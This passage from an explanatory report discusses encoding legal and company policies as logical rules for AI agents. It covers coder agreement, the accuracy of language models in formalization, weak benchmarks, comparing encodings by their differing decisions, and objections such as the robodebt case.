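In the same proportions, 400 pages of policy would take about 4,640 hours, or 580 eight-hour days. This is probably too pessimistic for a company, because it assumes descriptions of criminal cases at least twice as long as the law itself. A person could instead test the company's deletion rules by deciding the right answer for each of the 16 possible combinations of facts.

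Several coders could finish sooner by dividing the documents among them, but only if their rules fit together.

### How far coders agree

Two experiments tested how closely coders agree when they encode the same sections of the Australian Copyright Act in defeasible deontic logic. In the first, three legally trained coders who already knew the logic worked alone, then met for two hours to agree on a list of atoms, and then encoded other sections separately. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* compares their results with those of the second experiment, in which two groups of four law students in Dhaka encoded some sections under the research team's supervision and then others without it.

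| Coders | Sections | Atoms in common | Rules in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three coders, alone | 40, 41, 41A, 42 | 39.6% | 16.9% |
| Three coders, after agreeing on atoms | 31, 32, 36 | 84.9% | 38.7% |
| Two groups, supervised | 31, 32, 36 | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Two groups, unsupervised | 40, 41, 41A, 42, 46 | 58.2% | 37.5% |

The researchers calculated these figures after matching atoms and rules that differed only in form. In a literal comparison, the three coders shared no rules when they worked alone and 1% of rules after they had agreed on atoms.

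Coders agree on rules less often than on atoms because two rules match only if all their parts do. If each atom independently had an 85% chance of matching, a rule with three atoms would match only 61% of the time (0.85³). Coders also build rules differently. One of the three coders put the words "other than a computer program" into a single rule as a negated condition, while another wrote three rules and a priority. Such different versions can give the same verdicts, so low agreement does not always mean that an engine would decide cases differently.

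The 97% agreement is weak evidence of how well coders agree when they work unaided. The research team had trained and monitored both groups, so some of the agreement may reflect the team's own reading of the act. The figure also comes from a single comparison between two groups. When the same students later worked without supervision, agreement fell to 37.5%, even though they had more practice by then. The later sections of the act may have been harder, and the students were neither experienced coders nor native speakers of English.

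The two rows for independent work are the fairest to compare because they cover nearly the same sections. Agreement on rules was 17% for the three coders and 37.5% for the students, so the newer encoding method may have helped. But the students worked in groups, and the two research teams matched rules in different ways.

Agreement also differs from accuracy. Two coders who both read "may keep" in r4 as "must keep" agree perfectly, and both are wrong.

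### What language models get right

Language models make the first draft of an encoding much faster and cheaper. Kaewsawee and colleagues processed 81 pages of university policies in 35 minutes on a consumer graphics card, and estimated that the same job would cost at most $12 with the commercial models they considered. At four to five pages a day, a person would need 16 to 20 working days.

Horner and colleagues tested accuracy on 22 passages of the Australian telecommunications code, for which experts had written 52 rules. A model's rule counted as a full match only if its conditions and conclusion both meant the same as an expert rule's. The best recall was 69%, or 36 of the 52 rules. GPT-4o achieved the best precision, 81%, when it received all the passages at once, but in that set-up it wrote only 36 rules and reproduced 56% of the experts' rules. GPT-4o with extra training on other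 parts of the code came close to both figures, with 80% precision and 69% recall.

These models date from 2025 or earlier and are well out of date, so current ones should do better. Their types of error are still worth knowing, because anyone who checks one rule at a time would miss two of them. The models gave the same fact different names in different passages, such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days", which an engine treats as unrelated. They also wrote conditions, such as "clause 8.2.1(c) complied with", that no other rule established, so the rules that relied on them could never apply. The earlier mistake of turning a permission into an obligation did not recur in the final experiments.

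The study left out priorities because the passages contained few of them. Its scores therefore do not show whether a model would have found r2 > r1.

Kaewsawee and colleagues turned 351 of their 443 university rules, or 79%, into well-formed logical formulas. A well-formed formula can still misstate its rule, so this figure measures yield rather than accuracy. The model correctly classified 86.9% of the rules as obligations, permissions or prohibitions, which leaves 58 errors. It was weakest on permissions, misclassifying 22 of 75 as obligations. The researchers also tested the finished constraints for a subset of 69 rules on example data and found a precision of 97.7% and a recall of 77.8%.

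The same classifier did much worse on 200 clauses from lease contracts. Its average F1 score across the types of norm fell from 0.81 to 0.37, and its score for permissions was 0.04. Leases often express a permission as "Tenant shall be entitled to", which the model classified as a duty because of the word "shall". The model was Mistral 7B, which is small, and a stronger one would probably classify this phrase correctly. But the drop is a good reason for a person to check a sample from every department's documents, since good results on the Retention Standard may not carry over to a policy by another author. Structural tests like those in NOMOS would not catch such misreadings.

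### Why one reference encoding is a doubtful yardstick

Precision and recall are calculated on the assumption that the experts' encoding is correct, but Horner and colleagues found cases where it was incomplete. One clause requires a supplier to explain its internal priorities to consumers who are unhappy with the timeframe for a complaint or who want it treated as urgent. The experts had encoded only the first group. Some models also wrote rules for the second group, which the text supports, and this lowered their precision.

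A model could also lose precision by being more detailed than the experts. For another clause, the experts wrote three rules, while the models typically wrote six. Since each expert rule could match only one of the model's rules, at least three of the six counted as errors, even if the six together meant the same as the experts' three. The expert rules were also difficult to count, and the team that first used this reference set reported 36 for these passages, whereas Horner and colleagues counted 52.

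Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, found similar faults in benchmarks for translating English into temporal logic. They removed up to 48% of the entries for problems such as wrong or trivial reference formulas, ambiguous wording, and test questions that also appeared in the training data. In one instruction, "there" could refer to either of two places, but the benchmark accepted only one.

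Benchmarks can also be too easy. When Saha and colleagues had four language-model generators translate short instructions averaging nine words, all four gave formulas with the same meaning for 87% of them. For Virginia driving laws, which averaged 273 words, the figure was only 25%. Their system compares the models' formulas, finds sequences of events on which they differ, and prompts the models to revise them. The final formulas met a necessary condition for correctness for 89 of 106 laws, so the formulas for at least 17 laws were still wrong.

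Accuracy is hard to measure for statutes even with a careful benchmark. Horner and colleagues point out that only a court can say authoritatively what a provision means, and that courts do this only for provisions that come up in a dispute. A company is better placed, because the encoder can ask the department what it meant by Retention Standard 4.1. *An Evaluation of Methodologies for Legal Formalization* (2022) argues that evaluation centred on people is the best way to judge a formalization method. For the company, this would mean having the people who wrote the policies review the decisions that the encoded rules produce.

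### Comparing encodings by their decisions

Another option is to compare several encodings and have an expert look only at the cases where their results differ. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, did this with ten provisions of EU law. They had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, encode each provision as a tree of yes-or-no conditions. A language model then matched the conditions across the trees, and a solver searched for combinations of facts on which two trees gave different answers.

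Suppose two models encode when a record counts as held:

- f_A = register ∧ ¬release
- f_B = register

The solver looks for facts that make exactly one of f_A and f_B true (f_A ⊕ f_B). Here the only such combination is a record with both a register entry and a release notice, which is the conflict between r5 and r6. The company would have found this conflict without a reference encoding or a list of known conflicts.

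The method can compare two trees only if they share enough conditions. Of 360 pairs, 304 did, and about half of these disagreed on at least one case. Pairs with more structure in common did not have noticeably fewer disagreements (rank correlation 0.09). Someone comparing two similar encodings by eye may therefore miss a difference that changes verdicts.

Some of the disagreements reflected real ambiguity. Eight models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that infers people's race from biometric data for the police. Four applied the act's law-enforcement exemption to any such use, while the other four applied it only if the police had acquired the data lawfully. Civil-society groups disagree with the European Commission's guidelines about how to read the same clause.

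Other disagreements came from plain mistakes. Under EU consumer law, a contract term counts as not individually negotiated if the company drafted it in advance or cannot prove that it negotiated the term. Kimi K2.5's encoding required both conditions. Comparison with other models revealed this error but not a second one in the same provision, because another model had made it too.

The main weakness of the method is that the models can share errors. The nine models may well have been trained on much of the same text, and they were given only the provision, without definitions or official guidance. A model also did the matching, and Vernie and Grabmair could not measure how accurate it was. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, so the share of pairs that disagree may have changed. The method works with any encodings, including human ones. The study used only about five million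 tokens, so a company could afford to repeat such a comparison whenever a policy changes.

### The case that the effort is unrealistic

Governments have tried encoding on a larger scale, in projects called "rules as code". Diver argues that legal rules take effect only when someone interprets them in the circumstances of a case, and that this openness is part of how law protects people. Someone who disagrees with how a written rule is applied can argue about what it means, but self-executing code acts before they can do so. An encoder of r4 who decides that a complaint closes after 90 days of silence decides this for every customer, probably without hearing from any of them.

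The person who decides how to interpret a policy may not have read it. According to *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for statutes, lawyers in French agencies write a detailed specification of the law and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) write that people long treated encoding as literal translation, and that recent research questions this. Encoding r1 still requires someone to interpret its clause, although keeping the rule close to the clause makes that interpretation easier to find.

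Upkeep adds work every year. If a tenth of the 400 pages changed each year, rewriting the rules would take another 8 to 10 days. Testing could take much longer, because it would have to cover more than the amended pages.

Vague terms can't be fully encoded, however much time the coders spend. The three copyright coders marked phrases such as "sufficient acknowledgment of the work" as needing a person's judgement. If many of a company's rules contain such phrases, the agent must either keep asking for help or rely on a language model's reading of the facts, and the formal rules settle only the questions that don't need such judgement.

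The most serious objection is that software repeats a legal error in every case it handles. Australia's welfare agency used an automated system, known as robodebt, to match data and demand repayment from people it had supposedly overpaid. Because the system contained legal errors, the government raised hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts, and a class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. Faster software would have produced the debts sooner, and a record of each calculation would have helped only if someone had checked the method against the law.

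### Replies to the objections

Some of these objections are weaker for a company than for a state. A company writes its own policies, so it can ask the author what a sentence means and rewrite it if the answer is unclear. Customers and employees still need a way to challenge a decision, as Diver's argument implies, but the company can provide one without abandoning the encoded rules. Diver also quotes Waddington, for whom rules as code is a way to help people work with legislation rather than to automate legal decisions.

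Robodebt is a strong argument for reviewing encoded rules before running them. It gives less reason to leave the rules as text, because an AI agent that interprets the text can also repeat one misreading thousands of times. With encoded rules, a lawyer can at least read the interpretation before the agent acts on it.

A company can also encode only the rules for actions that are irreversible or carry legal risk. Suppose these fill 40 of the 400 pages. Writing them would take 8 to 10 days at the usual rate, or about 58 days with testing, using the proportions in the Italian estimate. The company should choose which actions to cover, then encode every clause that affects them. If it encoded r1 because deletion is risky but left out r2 because legal holds belong to another department, the engine would derive an obligation for the agent to delete held records.

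De Sousa and Andrews, whom Diver also cites, recommend drafting the rules and the text at the same time so that each can influence the other. *Catala* proposes that lawyers and programmers work together from the start, with the lawyers reviewing the code as it develops. If the support team had drafted r4 this way, the encoder would have asked whether "may keep" still allows deletion, and the team could have answered in the guideline. This is harder with the existing 400 pages, some of whose authors may have left.

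Disagreement between encodings can show where questions to a policy's author are most useful. Before adopting a policy, a company could have two people or several models encode the draft, and send its author the cases on which the encodings differ. The author can then rewrite an ambiguous sentence or correct a faulty rule. To find errors that all the encodings share, the author should also decide some cases on which the encodings agree, without seeing their answers.
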